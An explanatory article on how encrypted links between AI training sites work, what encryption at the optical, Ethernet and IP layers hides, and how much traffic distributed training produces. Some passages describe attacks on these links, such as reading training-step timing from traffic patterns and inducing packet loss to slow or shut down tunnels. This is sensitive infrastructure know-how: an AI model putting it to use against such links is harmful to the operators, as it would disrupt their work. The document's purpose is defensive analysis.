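# What encrypted links between AI training sites reveal, and how they can be disrupted

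## What is an encrypted tunnel over a shared link, and what does it leave unprotected?

An encrypted tunnel is a path between two devices that encrypt all data entering it and decrypt the data at the far end. Organizations with several sites use these tunnels to run one private network over cables that belong to someone else, usually a carrier (a company that transports other parties' data). The connection is usually a shared link, meaning that its fiber, conduit (the buried pipe that holds the cables), equipment or capacity also serves other customers.

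A company that trains a large AI model may need such links because one site cannot always house enough chips or supply enough electricity for the biggest training runs. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In each training step, the model processes a batch of data and the training software then adjusts the parameters. A run consists of a great many steps.

The gradient is a set of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction and size of each parameter's change at each training step. When two sites train copies of a model on different data, they have to combine their gradients, so they send them over the link in volumes that can strain a long-distance connection.

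A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters and whatever else the software needs to resume from that point. Engineers save one at intervals so that a crash loses only the work done since the last save. The most obvious reason to encrypt the link is that copying a full checkpoint to another site sends the entire model across it, and a thief who obtained a readable copy would have the model.

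### One packet from site A to site B

Suppose a server at site A has part of a gradient to send to a server at site B. It puts the numbers into packets, each with a header containing the addresses of both servers. An employee or intruder with access to site A's own network can read both the addresses and the gradient values.

The packet then reaches the encryptor, which may be a separate box or a function inside a router. Fedyk (2019), in *Ethernet*, a proposal to the standards body IEEE, uses the customary names for the encryptor's two sides: red for the user's side, where data is readable, and black for the side facing the outside network. In the tunnel mode of IPsec, the standard for encrypting Internet Protocol packets, the encryptor encrypts the whole original packet, including its header, and places the result inside a new packet in a format called ESP. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security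 Glossary, Version 2*, notes that IPsec requires tunnel mode whenever either end is a gateway, a device that encrypts on behalf of the machines behind it.

*Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, by Hopps, lays out such a packet as an outer header, then the ESP header, then the payload. The outer header holds the readable address and control information that the network needs to deliver the packet. It carries the addresses of the two encryptors, while the servers' addresses are hidden. The tunnel adds roughly 50 bytes to a 1,400-byte packet.

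Each of the carrier's routers must read the outer header to forward the packet. The routers cannot recover the gradient values or the servers' addresses, but each can log when a packet of about 1,450 bytes went from one encryptor's address to the other's. Carriers commonly keep such information in flow records, which give the endpoints, time, duration and size of a stream of packets. Someone who taps the fiber between two routers can see the same information without the carrier's knowledge.

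At site B, the second encryptor checks an authentication code that the encryptor at site A computed with a secret key. If anyone altered the packet in transit, the check fails and the encryptor discards the packet. Otherwise, it removes the outer header, decrypts the rest and forwards the original packet to site B's network, where it is as readable as it was at site A.

Meier, Lenders and Vanbever, in *ditto*, a design for hiding traffic patterns between an organization's sites, assume much the same arrangement. The organization controls its local networks and the gateways at their edge, but not the tunnels between them. The attacker has access to every device and link outside the sites. She can record the time and size of each packet and can inject, modify, delay or drop packets, but she cannot read their contents. They argue that this is realistic because nobody can physically guard long-distance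 cables, and note that Amazon, Microsoft and OVH, a French cloud company, encrypt their links because they acknowledge the risk.

### What the customer buys, and what it shares

A buyer can get the path under the tunnel in five main ways. On the public internet, the carriers between the two sites choose the route, and packets compete with everyone else's for capacity. A carrier virtual network behaves like a private network inside the carrier's own network, with routers that use labels and configuration to keep customers' traffic separate. It is usually called a virtual private network, but "private" here does not imply encryption.

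A wavelength service is one color of light on a carrier's fiber, leased as a circuit with a fixed data rate. Dark fiber is leased or bought without transmission equipment, which the customer supplies. A few very large companies also lay their own cable.

| Path | Fiber strands | Conduit | Switching and optical equipment | Outside staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet | Shared | Shared | Shared, often across several carriers | Staff of every carrier on the route |
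| Carrier virtual network | Shared | Shared | Shared, usually within one carrier | The carrier's staff |
| Wavelength service | Shared, one color per customer | Shared | Shared optical equipment, no shared packet routers | The carrier's staff |
| Dark fiber | Customer's own | Usually shared | Customer's own, often housed in the provider's huts | The provider's field crews |
| Self-built fiber | Customer's own | Own, or rented space in another owner's | Customer's own | Construction and repair contractors |

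Further down the table, the customer depends on less equipment run by others, and fewer people can monitor the traffic remotely. Physical exposure falls much less. A dark-fiber customer shares no fiber strands with anyone, but an excavator that cuts through the conduit severs its strands along with all the others. Self-built cable often follows the same road, railway or bridge as other cables because those are the places where builders can get permission to dig.

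A site with no outside connection sends no traffic that could be recorded and has no link that could be cut. Staff carry data in and finished models out on physical media. However, the site cannot exchange gradients with another site at every step, so all the chips for a synchronous run, and all the power for them, have to be in one place.

### Content, traffic flow and availability

An encrypted link provides confidentiality, meaning that an outsider without the key cannot read what the packets contain. Buyers can easily assume that it provides security in general, but two other properties matter for a training run, and encryption alone provides neither.

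Traffic-flow confidentiality hides the volume, timing, packet sizes and endpoints of traffic. It protects against traffic analysis, which Shirey defines as inference from the observable characteristics of a data flow, even when the data is encrypted. These characteristics include the identities and locations of the source and destination, and the flow's presence, amount, frequency and duration. *The History of Traffic Analysis* (Borrmann, Kvetkas et al., 2013), a US National Security Agency (NSA) brochure, compares traffic analysis to studying envelopes without opening them. Many letters from doctors and insurers suggest a serious illness, and many from collection agencies suggest debt.

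A strong cipher does not by itself hide the pattern of packet sizes and timing. If packets of sizes *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on enter the tunnel at times *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, an encryptor that handles each packet as it comes sends out packets of sizes *s*₁ + *c*, *s*₂ + *c*, *s*₃ + *c* at times *t*₁ + *d*, *t*₂ + *d*, *t*₃ + *d*, where *c* is the size of the added header and *d* is the processing delay. Both are close to constant, so the differences between sizes and the gaps between packets stay almost the same, whatever the key length. Optical-layer encryption, which works on fixed-rate frames, hides more of this pattern. Meier and colleagues report that researchers have used such patterns on the internet to infer which websites people visited, which films they streamed, and even the contents of voice calls.

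Kent's *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, the specification of the ESP format, offers only "limited traffic flow confidentiality". Fedyk quotes the conditions Kent attaches to this protection. The encryptors must conceal the ultimate source and destination, for instance by running in tunnel mode between gateways, and enough traffic must flow between them to mask the individual streams. A tunnel between two training sites can meet the first condition, but the second looks harder to meet because a large training run may be nearly the only heavy traffic in its tunnel, with too little other traffic to mask it.

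Encrypting the contents of packets does not by itself hide the flow of traffic. On a point-to-point link, Shirey explains, a sender can encrypt every packet and fill every gap with random data, so that a wiretapper sees one unbroken stream. Shirey calls this full traffic-flow confidentiality and holds that only a partial form is possible across a shared medium or from end to end in a network, because the lower layers need the addresses. Hopps nevertheless claims "full" protection for an IPsec tunnel that sends packets of one size at a constant rate. The two differ mostly in what they mean by "full". Hopps means that the tunnel hides the size and frequency of traffic, but the outer header still reveals which two encryptors are communicating.

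Encryption does not protect availability, the link's ability to carry data when its owner needs it. Cutting the fiber or discarding packets stops encrypted traffic just as it stops unencrypted traffic. An attacker can also cause loss by flipping a bit in a packet, because the encryptor's authentication check, which keeps out false gradients, discards any packet that has been altered.

Constant-rate tunnels have the same dependence, even though they are designed to defeat observers. Hopps describes two kinds. The first lowers its sending rate when the network loses packets. The second keeps a fixed rate, and Hopps restricts it to paths that the user fully controls and recommends a circuit breaker as a last resort. If losses stay above a set level for a set time, the breaker disables the tunnel's traffic and alerts an operator. Anyone who can cause packet loss can therefore slow the first kind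 of tunnel and shut down the second without knowing any key. Protecting against this requires spare capacity, other routes and quick repair.

### The fleet maneuvers of 1933

NSA's *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis* describes how the US Navy tested what an outsider can learn from traffic alone, using the Japanese fleet's summer maneuvers of 1933. Three years earlier, the Navy had followed Japanese maneuvers by decoding the messages, but the results came too late for a commander at sea, and Japan then replaced the code. Lieutenant Joseph Wenger, head of radio intelligence for the US Asiatic Fleet, proposed to find out what intercept stations could learn from callsigns, addresses, frequencies and message lengths, without attacking the codes.

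Wenger had 36 men, spread over Guam, the Philippines, Beijing and a ship. They recorded the date, time, sender, recipient and serial number of each transmission, and kept a card for every callsign that showed which others it communicated with, how often, and on what frequencies. They identified the radio networks by grouping callsigns by frequency. Before the maneuvers began, Wenger had worked out the fleet's frequency plan and used it to infer the chain of command. Knowing the chain of command then helped to identify the secret callsigns.

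The first signs of mobilization came in February, when new callsigns appeared. In March the operators on Guam noticed that less experienced radiomen had taken over at the main stations in Tokyo and Sasebo. On 17 May two stations detected a reorganization of the fleet, and by mid-June the Guam operators could describe how all Japanese naval forces were organized, including a new Fourth Fleet made up of ships that Japan normally kept in reserve.

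The case is valuable because Wenger arranged for a check by sending copies of the traffic to Washington for decryption. Station HYPO's *Traffic Analysis Part 1 of 4* (2024) reports that three years later, codebreakers had recovered enough of the new code to confirm that his 115-page report was essentially accurate. According to the NSA history, however, they were already reading about half of the intercepted messages at the time of the exercise, which is slightly at odds with a three-year wait. The commander of the Asiatic Fleet asked for a permanent intercept unit near Manila without waiting for the confirmation.

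Wenger's stations succeeded partly because they had organization lists and reports from the naval attaché in Tokyo, and because Japanese operators made careless slips that an encryptor would not make. They were also intercepting radio, which anyone with a receiver can pick up, whereas tapping fiber requires access to the cable or the equipment.

The Americans lost part of this advantage in 1934, when the Japanese navy changed callsigns and addresses at least monthly, shifted frequencies and lowered its transmitting power. They collected little traffic that year, though they could still report where the main forces were. The Japanese measures changed how messages were addressed and transmitted, which had been the source of the leak.

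Wenger's reasoning applies fairly well to training sites. He argued that a navy can change its codes overnight when war breaks out but cannot quickly replace a traffic-handling system that took years to build. When Japan changed its main naval code in August 1942, the US Pacific command concluded in that evening's summary that it would have to rely "almost entirely on traffic analysis" (quoted in Borrmann et al.). The operator of two data centers can replace its keys every hour, but it cannot move the buildings or easily change how often they need to exchange data.

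### Who watches and who disrupts

Barnes (2015), in *Confidentiality Threat Model*, separates passive attacks, which access a flow without modifying it, from active attacks, which modify it. "Passive" in this sense has nothing to do with effort, since a passive attack may require breaking into a device and altering it. The people who might take an interest in a link between training sites differ mainly in where they stand:

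- A fiber tapper has physical access to the cable somewhere along the route and copies the light. The tapper gets packet sizes, timing and readable headers, and the link keeps working.
- An intruder in a carrier controls some of the equipment that forwards the traffic. That gives the tapper's view and possibly the carrier's own records, plus the ability to delay, divert or drop packets.
- A remote attacker has no place on the path and can only send traffic towards addresses that are reachable from outside. One old method is the SYN flood, which Shirey describes: the attacker sends a host a mass of requests to open connections, each with a false return address, and the host sets aside memory for every one until it has none left for real users. A dark-fiber link with no address on the internet offers this attacker very little to aim at.
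- A digger or saboteur cuts the cable. This takes no knowledge of networks and yields no information, and the sites lose the link just the same whether the person with the excavator meant to do it or not.

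## What does a training run send between sites?

Most developers would rather not depend on a long-distance link. The research group Epoch AI predicts in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that companies will put as much power as they can into single campuses and split a training run only when they have no other option.

Electricity is usually the obstacle to building a single large site. Epoch cites the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, who said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt (GW) but that 5 GW would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts (MW) or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. A company that wants several gigawatts may get them sooner through smaller connections in different regions, but it then has to join the sites with fiber. Microsoft built its second large training site so far from the first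 because it needed the land and the power, according to its paper *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

### Which exchanges cross the long link

Engineers can divide training among chips in several ways, which differ greatly in how much data the chips have to exchange. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication over several chips. These chips swap partial results many times in every training step, so they have to sit close together.

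Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips some of the model's layers. The software splits each batch into small pieces called microbatches. Each group sends its intermediate results for a microbatch to the group with the next layers, which later sends back the gradients for those results.

In data parallelism, each group trains its own copy of the model on different data, so the groups only need to combine their gradients once per step.

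*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes how Meta arranges these methods for runs that span several buildings. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings because it tolerates delay and low bandwidth best. It uses pipeline parallelism between zones of a building and tensor parallelism within a zone.

This arrangement is not always the fastest. The volume of gradients depends on the number of parameters and does not grow with the batch. The size of a pipeline transfer is proportional to *H* × *S* × *m*, where *H* is the width of the model, *S* the length of the text sequences and *m* the size of a microbatch. The software repeats the transfer for every microbatch and every block of layers, so the total pipeline traffic grows with the batch.

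Li and colleagues compared data parallelism with a pipeline split across the link between sites, using small clusters in which that link had a sixteenth of the full bandwidth. Data parallelism was 28% faster for a 17-billion-parameter model that uses every parameter on each token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, on each token, so it has many parameters, and therefore large gradients, relative to the computation it does. For a 40-billion-parameter model of this kind with 128 experts, the pipeline split was 49% faster.

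How training is divided between sites changes what the link carries. Data parallelism sends a large volume of data once per step. In a simulation based on one of Meta's production runs, a pipeline split across buildings produced hundreds of transfers per step. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo let sites work alone for many steps, so they use the link far less often than either.

### What companies have built and measured

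Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin through a dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network). Microsoft says that sites in different states can work on one training job. It puts the network's total at 120,000 miles of new and repurposed fiber, but in *Infinite scale*, a post published with the announcement, it gives the same figure for new fiber alone. The industry often counts the length of each fiber strand separately, so the routes are probably much shorter. Microsoft does not say in either post whose conduits the cables use.

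These are company claims about capacity. Neither post gives a measured data rate between the sites or names a model the company trained across them. The Wisconsin site officially began operating only in June 2026, according to the Russian trade report *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (ServerNews, 2026).

Meta has published measurements of this traffic. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs (the chips most used for AI) in one building, and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. Li and colleagues report that 11.3% of all network traffic in the large runs passed between buildings. They also report that 99% of the measured delays between buildings were at most 85 microseconds, the time light takes to travel about 17 km through fiber, so nearly all of this traffic stayed within a fairly small area.

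To test longer distances, the team put spools of up to 500 km of fiber between two clusters and timed exchanges among at most 16 GPUs. It simulated the effect of long delays at the scale of 100,000 GPUs. Meta's experience therefore shows that very large runs work across neighboring buildings, but gives only indirect evidence about sites in different states.

Google has split training runs across data centers since at least Gemini 1 Ultra, according to *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). It also describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha, about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth some 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Epoch AI reports that Google used data parallelism to split its Gemini 2.5 run across nearby buildings.

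In April 2026 Google announced Virgo, a network that can connect 134,000 of its TPU 8t training chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Techzine's *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference* (2026) describes Virgo as the basis for Google's training capacity in the coming years. The million-chip figure is how many chips Google says the network can connect, and doesn't show that any training run has used that many.

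Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA tested data parallelism with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. This is the longest link in these accounts of large-model training.

Smaller operators have begun to join sites too. DriveNets, a network supplier, claims in *Scale-across AI* that its customer WhiteFiber turned two data centers 83 km apart into one logical cluster. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a system at three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. Each laboratory trains on its own restricted data, which never leaves the laboratory. A central server combines the resulting model weights, or parameters, which travel through encrypted SSH tunnels. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a small run across three supercomputers using a low-communication method, in which communication added 6% overhead.

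### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI has designed, on paper, a training run spread more widely than any that a company has described. Its 23 data centers would sit near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States that each have roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect them. Together they would draw 10 GW and train a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 100 days.

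Epoch estimates that increasing the batch size beyond 1.1 billion tokens would bring little benefit for this model. At that size, training on 2,000 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch wants the exchange to add at most 5% to each step, or roughly a quarter of a second.

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total about 1.15 petabits. Sending them takes about 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second (Pbps) in each direction between neighboring sites. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km, so the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. If no exchange overlapped with computation, the links would carry gradients about 4% of the time.

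A 6 Pbps link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But Epoch estimates that the fiber and switches would cost only $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers, because most of the fiber cost is for digging the trench.

The design seems sound as a calculation of capacity, but Epoch assumes that the exchange runs at the full speed of the link, which real software does not reach automatically. On Meta's fiber spools, Li and colleagues had to tune 2-gigabyte gradient exchanges by hand once the clusters were more than 100 km apart. Epoch also doubts that these particular plants would be ready to provide so much power, and uses them to show that comparable capacity exists.

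### A two-site example

In a hypothetical training run, two sites 1,100 km apart, roughly the straight-line distance between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, train a model with one trillion parameters. Each site has a full copy of the model and computes for 15 seconds on its share of the batch. It then adds up the gradients from its own chips, sends the total to the other site and receives the other site's total. The link carries 3.2 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction, and each parameter's gradient takes 2 bytes.

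- Data per exchange: 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 terabits, each way
- Time to send it: 16 ÷ 3.2 = 5 seconds
- Length of a full step: 15 + 5 = 20 seconds
- Share of the time the link is busy: 5 ÷ 20 = 25%
- Average rate over the step: 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 Tbps each way

The link carries almost no traffic for 15 seconds, then runs at full rate for 5, and repeats this cycle 4,320 times a day. Each site sends about 8.6 petabytes a day. Light takes about 5.5 milliseconds to travel through 1,100 km of fiber, which is negligible compared with the 5-second exchange. These figures exclude packet headers. The headers that the tunnel adds to 1,400-byte packets would increase the volume by about 4%.

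A 20-second step is realistic for a large run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 20 seconds for ordinary steps in tests at Meta. Ordinary equipment can also reach the link speed, since four 800 Gbps wavelengths provide 3.2 Tbps.

### When computation and exchange overlap

Engineers try to keep the chips from waiting for the link. A training step has a forward pass, in which data goes through the layers from first to last, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients from the last layer to the first. Li and colleagues explain that Meta's software starts to exchange each layer's gradients while the chips are still computing the gradients for earlier layers.

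Suppose the backward pass takes 10 of the 15 seconds and the model has 100 layers of equal size. Every 0.1 seconds, another layer's gradients are ready. They total 20 gigabytes (GB) and take 0.05 seconds to send. The single 5-second block of traffic becomes 100 short bursts spread over 10 seconds, averaging 1.6 Tbps. The link is then quiet for about 5 seconds during the next forward pass. Only the final burst delays the next step, so a step takes little more than 15 seconds and the average rate over the whole step rises to almost 1.1 Tbps.

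Overlap often saves less time than this. If the software processes the batch as ten microbatches, one after another, and adds up their gradients before sending anything, no layer's total is ready until the last microbatch's backward pass. That pass takes about 1 second and the exchange takes 5, so the two can overlap for only about 1 second. The step then takes about 19 seconds, and the traffic looks much as it did without overlap.

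The traffic can also be heavier than in the two-site example. Meta's usual method spreads each copy of the model over chips in different buildings to save memory, so the chips have to fetch parameters across the link as well as combine gradients. Li and colleagues tested an alternative in which each building keeps a complete copy and sends only gradients to the others, as in the example.

### The other traffic

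Gradients are the largest regular flow, but the sites exchange other data too. The sizes below are rough estimates for the two-site model.

| Traffic | Direction | Approximate size | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Both ways | 2 TB each way | Every step |
| Full checkpoint | One way | 14 TB | At intervals, or after a failure |
| Text dataset | One way | 60 TB | Once, or in portions |
| Monitoring data | Towards the monitoring system | Under 50 GB per collection | Every few seconds |
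| Weights for reinforcement learning | From trainer to sample generators | 2 TB | After an update |
| Samples for reinforcement learning | From sample generators to trainer | Under 1 GB | In batches or continuously |

With a common method, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a model with one trillion parameters. Sending 14 TB takes 35 seconds on an empty link, or about three training steps if it is sent only during the quiet periods in each step.

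Some checkpoint transfers follow failures, so they come at irregular times. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. In their system, only the copy of the model with the faulty chip stops, and the others keep training while it recovers. To rejoin, the stopped copy fetches the current state directly from GPUs in healthy copies, within tens of seconds. If the healthy copies are at another site, this transfer shares the link with the gradients.

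Training text takes up little space. At 4 bytes per token, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens is 60 TB, as much as the gradients that one site sends in 30 steps. Images and video take up far more. A developer can store the data at both sites before the run starts, so that none of it crosses the link during training.

Monitoring traffic is small but regular. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. The store it reads from typically takes up less than 1 megabyte per GPU, and the table assumes 50,000 GPUs at the distant site. The tool is meant to find out why a run has stalled, so its traffic continues when gradient traffic stops.

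Reinforcement learning produces a different traffic pattern. The model generates answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers takes a lot of computing power but little communication, so a developer can do it at a separate site. Epoch AI expects a 10 GW cluster would in practice spend much of its computing power on this work and on generating synthetic training data.

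The traffic is then very lopsided. After an update, the trainer sends out new weights, 2 TB in the example, while 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each come back as about 400 MB of text.

How much data crosses the link also depends on the transfer software. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test with the trainer in one data center and the sample generators in another. When every copy of the generating model fetched its own weights over the link, each GPU waited 7.8 seconds. When one copy fetched the weights and passed them to the others locally, only that copy's two GPUs waited for the link, for 2.5 seconds. If the two-site trainer also sent the weights to just one copy, it would send 2 TB per update regardless of how many copies were at the other end. If ten copies fetched the weights separately, it would send 20 TB.

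## How do encryption at the optical, Ethernet and IP layers differ in what they hide?

Engineers describe a network as a stack of layers. At the bottom, optical equipment turns a stream of bits into light. Ethernet groups data into frames that travel over one link to the next device. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives packets addresses that routers use to forward them over many links.

Encryption at any of these layers hides the data and headers of the layers above it, so encrypting lower in the stack hides more. However, a device can only use headers it can read. If a router needs an IP address that a lower layer has encrypted, someone has to decrypt the traffic at that router. Lower-layer encryption therefore tends to end sooner, and the customer has to trust more equipment.

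### Optical-layer encryption

Carriers commonly use a standard called the optical transport network (OTN), which comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *Evolution of optical transport networks* (2025) gives the layout of its basic frame, which has 16,320 bytes:

- 64 bytes of overhead, which hold control information and identifiers
- 15,232 bytes of payload, which hold the customers' data
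- 1,024 bytes that the receiver uses to correct transmission errors

The equipment sends each frame immediately after the last. At 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), a frame takes 1.168 microseconds.

Path encryption protects the payload from where it enters the OTN to where it leaves. Electronic Design's *Securing the Optical Layer with OTN Encryption* describes equipment that encrypts the payload, whatever type of signal it contains, and puts the authentication code in reserved bytes of the overhead. The carriers' switches can forward the frames without decrypting them. They can still read identifiers for the circuit's two ends, but these refer to optical equipment and reveal nothing about the servers behind it.

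A customer that runs the encrypting terminals at both sites does not have to trust the carriers with its data. Nokia's *Key synchronization for end-to-end ODU service encryption* notes that this protection can extend across operators' boundaries, but that no standard covered the exchange of keys. Nokia's *A protocol for Optical Data Unit service encryption* proposes exchanging them in existing overhead bytes. Equipment from different makers may not work together if each maker uses the spare bytes in its own way, and the ITU forbids proprietary uses of reserved bytes. Nokia's *B1T OTN applications*, a contribution to an ITU meeting in October 2025, still proposed secure transport at this level for the fastest OTN links.

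The ITU has standardized a different method, FlexOsec, for the newer FlexO frames that carry 100 Gbps or more. It protects one span at a time, between two pieces of OTN equipment. According to the ITU's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024), the sender encrypts and authenticates the payload with AES-256-GCM, which hides data and detects changes to it. The alignment marks and overhead stay readable.

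FlexOsec hides customers' OTN frames, including their identifiers, inside the encrypted payload. The carrier holds the keys and decrypts the payload at the end of each span, so a customer that buys a wavelength with this protection is safe from someone who taps the fiber but has to trust the carrier.

### MACsec

MACsec encrypts individual Ethernet frames. According to a Nokia router manual, it leaves the hardware addresses of the receiving and sending devices readable at the start of each frame. It encrypts the rest of the frame's contents, including the whole IP packet and any VLAN tag, a label that separates different groups' traffic.

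Someone who taps a link encrypted with MACsec can see which two devices are communicating, how long each frame is and when it passed. *MAC Privacy protection* (Seaman, 2022), by the chair of the IEEE group responsible for MACsec, lists addresses, frame sizes and transmission timing as things a new privacy extension should make harder to connect to users and their activities.

Faster links have required changes to MACsec. IEEE 802.1's *802.1AE* notes that a 2013 amendment to the 2006 standard let devices protect more than 2³² frames, about 4.3 billion, with one key. A full 400 Gbps link carrying 9,000-byte packets would reach that number in about 13 minutes.

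MACsec normally works between two devices at the ends of one link. If the route between sites A and B passes through two intermediate routers, each router decrypts every frame and encrypts it again for the next link, so whoever controls either router can read the IP packets. If a single wavelength runs unbroken from A to B, nothing along the way decrypts the frames, because the amplifiers only boost the light.

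MACsec is unavailable on some carrier services. Tata Communications' *MACsec Encryption on AWS* explains that customers cannot use it on the carrier's connections to Amazon's cloud. Amazon supports MACsec only on dedicated connections, and Tata's are hosted connections, which customers get through a partner.

MACsec can still cross a network that forwards Ethernet frames unchanged. Cisco describes using it between data centers over the switching network of Equinix, a data center company, at up to full link speed. Equinix can see the addresses and sizes of the frames, but the customer keeps the keys.

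### IPsec

Traffic in an IPsec tunnel stays encrypted from one site's encryptor to the other's, so it can cross any number of carriers' networks, including the public internet, without the customer having to trust any carrier with the data. But every carrier on the route can see each packet's outer header, size and timing. Someone tapping the fiber can see them too, unless encryption at a lower layer hides them.

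IPsec is also harder to run at very high speeds. A full 400 Gbps link carries about 5.5 million IPsec packets per second if the original packets are 9,000 bytes long, or 31 million if they are 1,500 bytes. For each packet, the encryptor has to find the right tunnel, encrypt the data and build a new header. Microsoft cites IPsec's performance overhead and complexity as reasons to use MACsec between its regions.

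### How many bytes does encryption add?

A 1,500-byte IP packet takes up 1,538 bytes on an unencrypted Ethernet link. The extra 38 bytes are a 14-byte header, a 4-byte checksum, an 8-byte preamble that marks the start of the frame and a 12-byte gap before the next one.

*MACsec Privacy Rate Specification* (Fedyk, 2021) lists a security tag of 8 to 16 bytes and an authentication code of 8 to 16 bytes, so MACsec adds at most 32 bytes.

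IPsec tunnel mode with AES-GCM and an IPv4 outer header adds 56 bytes to packets of either 1,500 or 9,000 bytes:

- Outer IP header: 20 bytes
- ESP header: 8 bytes
- Initialization vector (a value that makes each encryption unique): 8 bytes
- Padding and trailer: 4 bytes
- Authentication code: 16 bytes

An IPv6 outer header is 20 bytes longer, which would bring the total to 76.

| Encryption | Space taken by a 1,500-byte packet | Space taken by a 9,000-byte packet |
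|---|---|---|
| None | 1,538 bytes | 9,038 bytes |
| MACsec | 1,570 bytes (+2.1%) | 9,070 bytes (+0.35%) |
| IPsec tunnel | 1,594 bytes (+3.6%) | 9,094 bytes (+0.62%) |
| IPsec tunnel inside MACsec | 1,626 bytes (+5.7%) | 9,126 bytes (+0.97%) |
| Encryption inside an OTN frame | No increase | No increase |

Optical encryption adds no extra bytes because the cipher replaces each payload byte with one encrypted byte, and the authentication code goes in overhead that the frame already has. OTN framing adds about 7% to the payload, mostly for error correction, with or without encryption.

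These overheads are small for a training run. In the two-site example, where each step includes a 5-second exchange, MACsec would add about 18 milliseconds per step and IPsec about 31 milliseconds if the servers sent 9,000-byte packets. With 1,500-byte packets, they would add roughly 100 and 180 milliseconds.

Packet size limits can cause more trouble than the lost capacity. Many internet paths accept packets of at most 1,500 bytes, but IPsec expands a 1,500-byte packet to 1,556 bytes. The encryptor then has to split the packet, or the servers have to send smaller ones. An operator with its own fiber can avoid this by allowing larger packets on all its equipment.

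The delay added by encryption matters even less. Microsoft's *Double encryption* reports "no measurable link latency increase" from MACsec. Adva Network Security's *Can you afford to operate your optical network without Layer 1 encryption* (2024) claims very low latency for optical encryption and says that MACsec and IPsec run at lower data rates, but Adva sells optical encryption and so has an interest in the comparison. A few microseconds in an encryptor would make no practical difference next to the 5.5 milliseconds that light takes to travel between the two sites.

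### Do constant-rate optical frames hide when a link is busy?

OTN equipment sends frames at a constant rate whether or not customers have data to send. Encrypting the whole payload might therefore hide the volume and timing of traffic from someone tapping the fiber, without using extra bandwidth. This depends on how the equipment fills the frames when there is no data, and on whether it encrypts the filler too.

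Ethernet links also transmit continuously. As ITU explains, fast Ethernet links send a stream of short coded blocks. Some blocks contain data, others mark the start or end of a packet, and idle blocks fill the gaps. MACsec encrypts the contents of frames before the equipment adds the markers and idle blocks, so the markers and idle blocks stay readable. A tapper who decodes the blocks can therefore measure every frame and gap, even though the light may look as steady when the link is quiet as when it is busy.

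Suppose the two training sites use eight 400 Gbps links with MACsec. A tapper would see almost only idle blocks for 15 seconds, while the chips compute. For the next 5 seconds, a frame of about 9,000 bytes would pass on each link roughly every 180 nanoseconds. The tapper could measure the length of the training step without decrypting anything.

OTN equipment can carry the same Ethernet traffic in several ways, which the ITU calls mappings:

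- Below 100 Gbps, the Generic Framing Procedure wraps each packet in a small frame and fills the spaces between packets with idle frames.
- At 100 Gbps and above, the Idle Mapping Procedure carries Ethernet's coded blocks and adds or removes idle blocks until the stream exactly fills the payload.
- The Generic Mapping Procedure can put a complete Ethernet signal, with its idle blocks, directly into FlexO frames. It uses padding to make up for small differences between the clocks of the two systems.

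All three put the filler inside the payload. If the equipment encrypts the whole payload, data and filler become one continuous stream of bits that look random. This is very close to the full traffic-flow confidentiality that Shirey describes for a point-to-point link.

The Generic Mapping Procedure's overhead contains a readable count of how much of each payload holds client data, but this count is practically the same on a quiet link as on a busy one. It depends on the bit rate of the whole Ethernet signal, including idle blocks, and that rate varies only with the accuracy of the sender's clock, by up to about 100 parts per million.

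With this protection, a tapper on the two-site link would see 3.2 Tbps of encrypted data throughout the 20-second step, although the sites send only 0.8 Tbps on average. The customer needs no extra bandwidth because it already has the full capacity of the wavelengths. The claim is therefore sound for path encryption and FlexOsec with these mappings, at least according to the standards. It does not hold for every link that uses OTN:

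- A router may encrypt with MACsec and pass the frames to optical equipment that does no encryption. The payload then contains readable markers and idle blocks. OTN equipment does scramble its frames, but it uses a published pattern to help the receiver keep time, so any compatible receiver can undo it.
- Optical modules that plug directly into routers can have the same weakness. According to the ITU, industry groups have adopted the FlexO frame format for long-distance Ethernet modules known as ZR and ZR+. A fixed frame hides nothing if MACsec is the only encryption on the link.
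- Encryption no longer hides the gaps once someone has removed it. If a carrier encrypts each span separately, anyone who controls its equipment between the spans can see the idle blocks. The same is true if the customer hands over an Ethernet signal and the carrier encrypts it.
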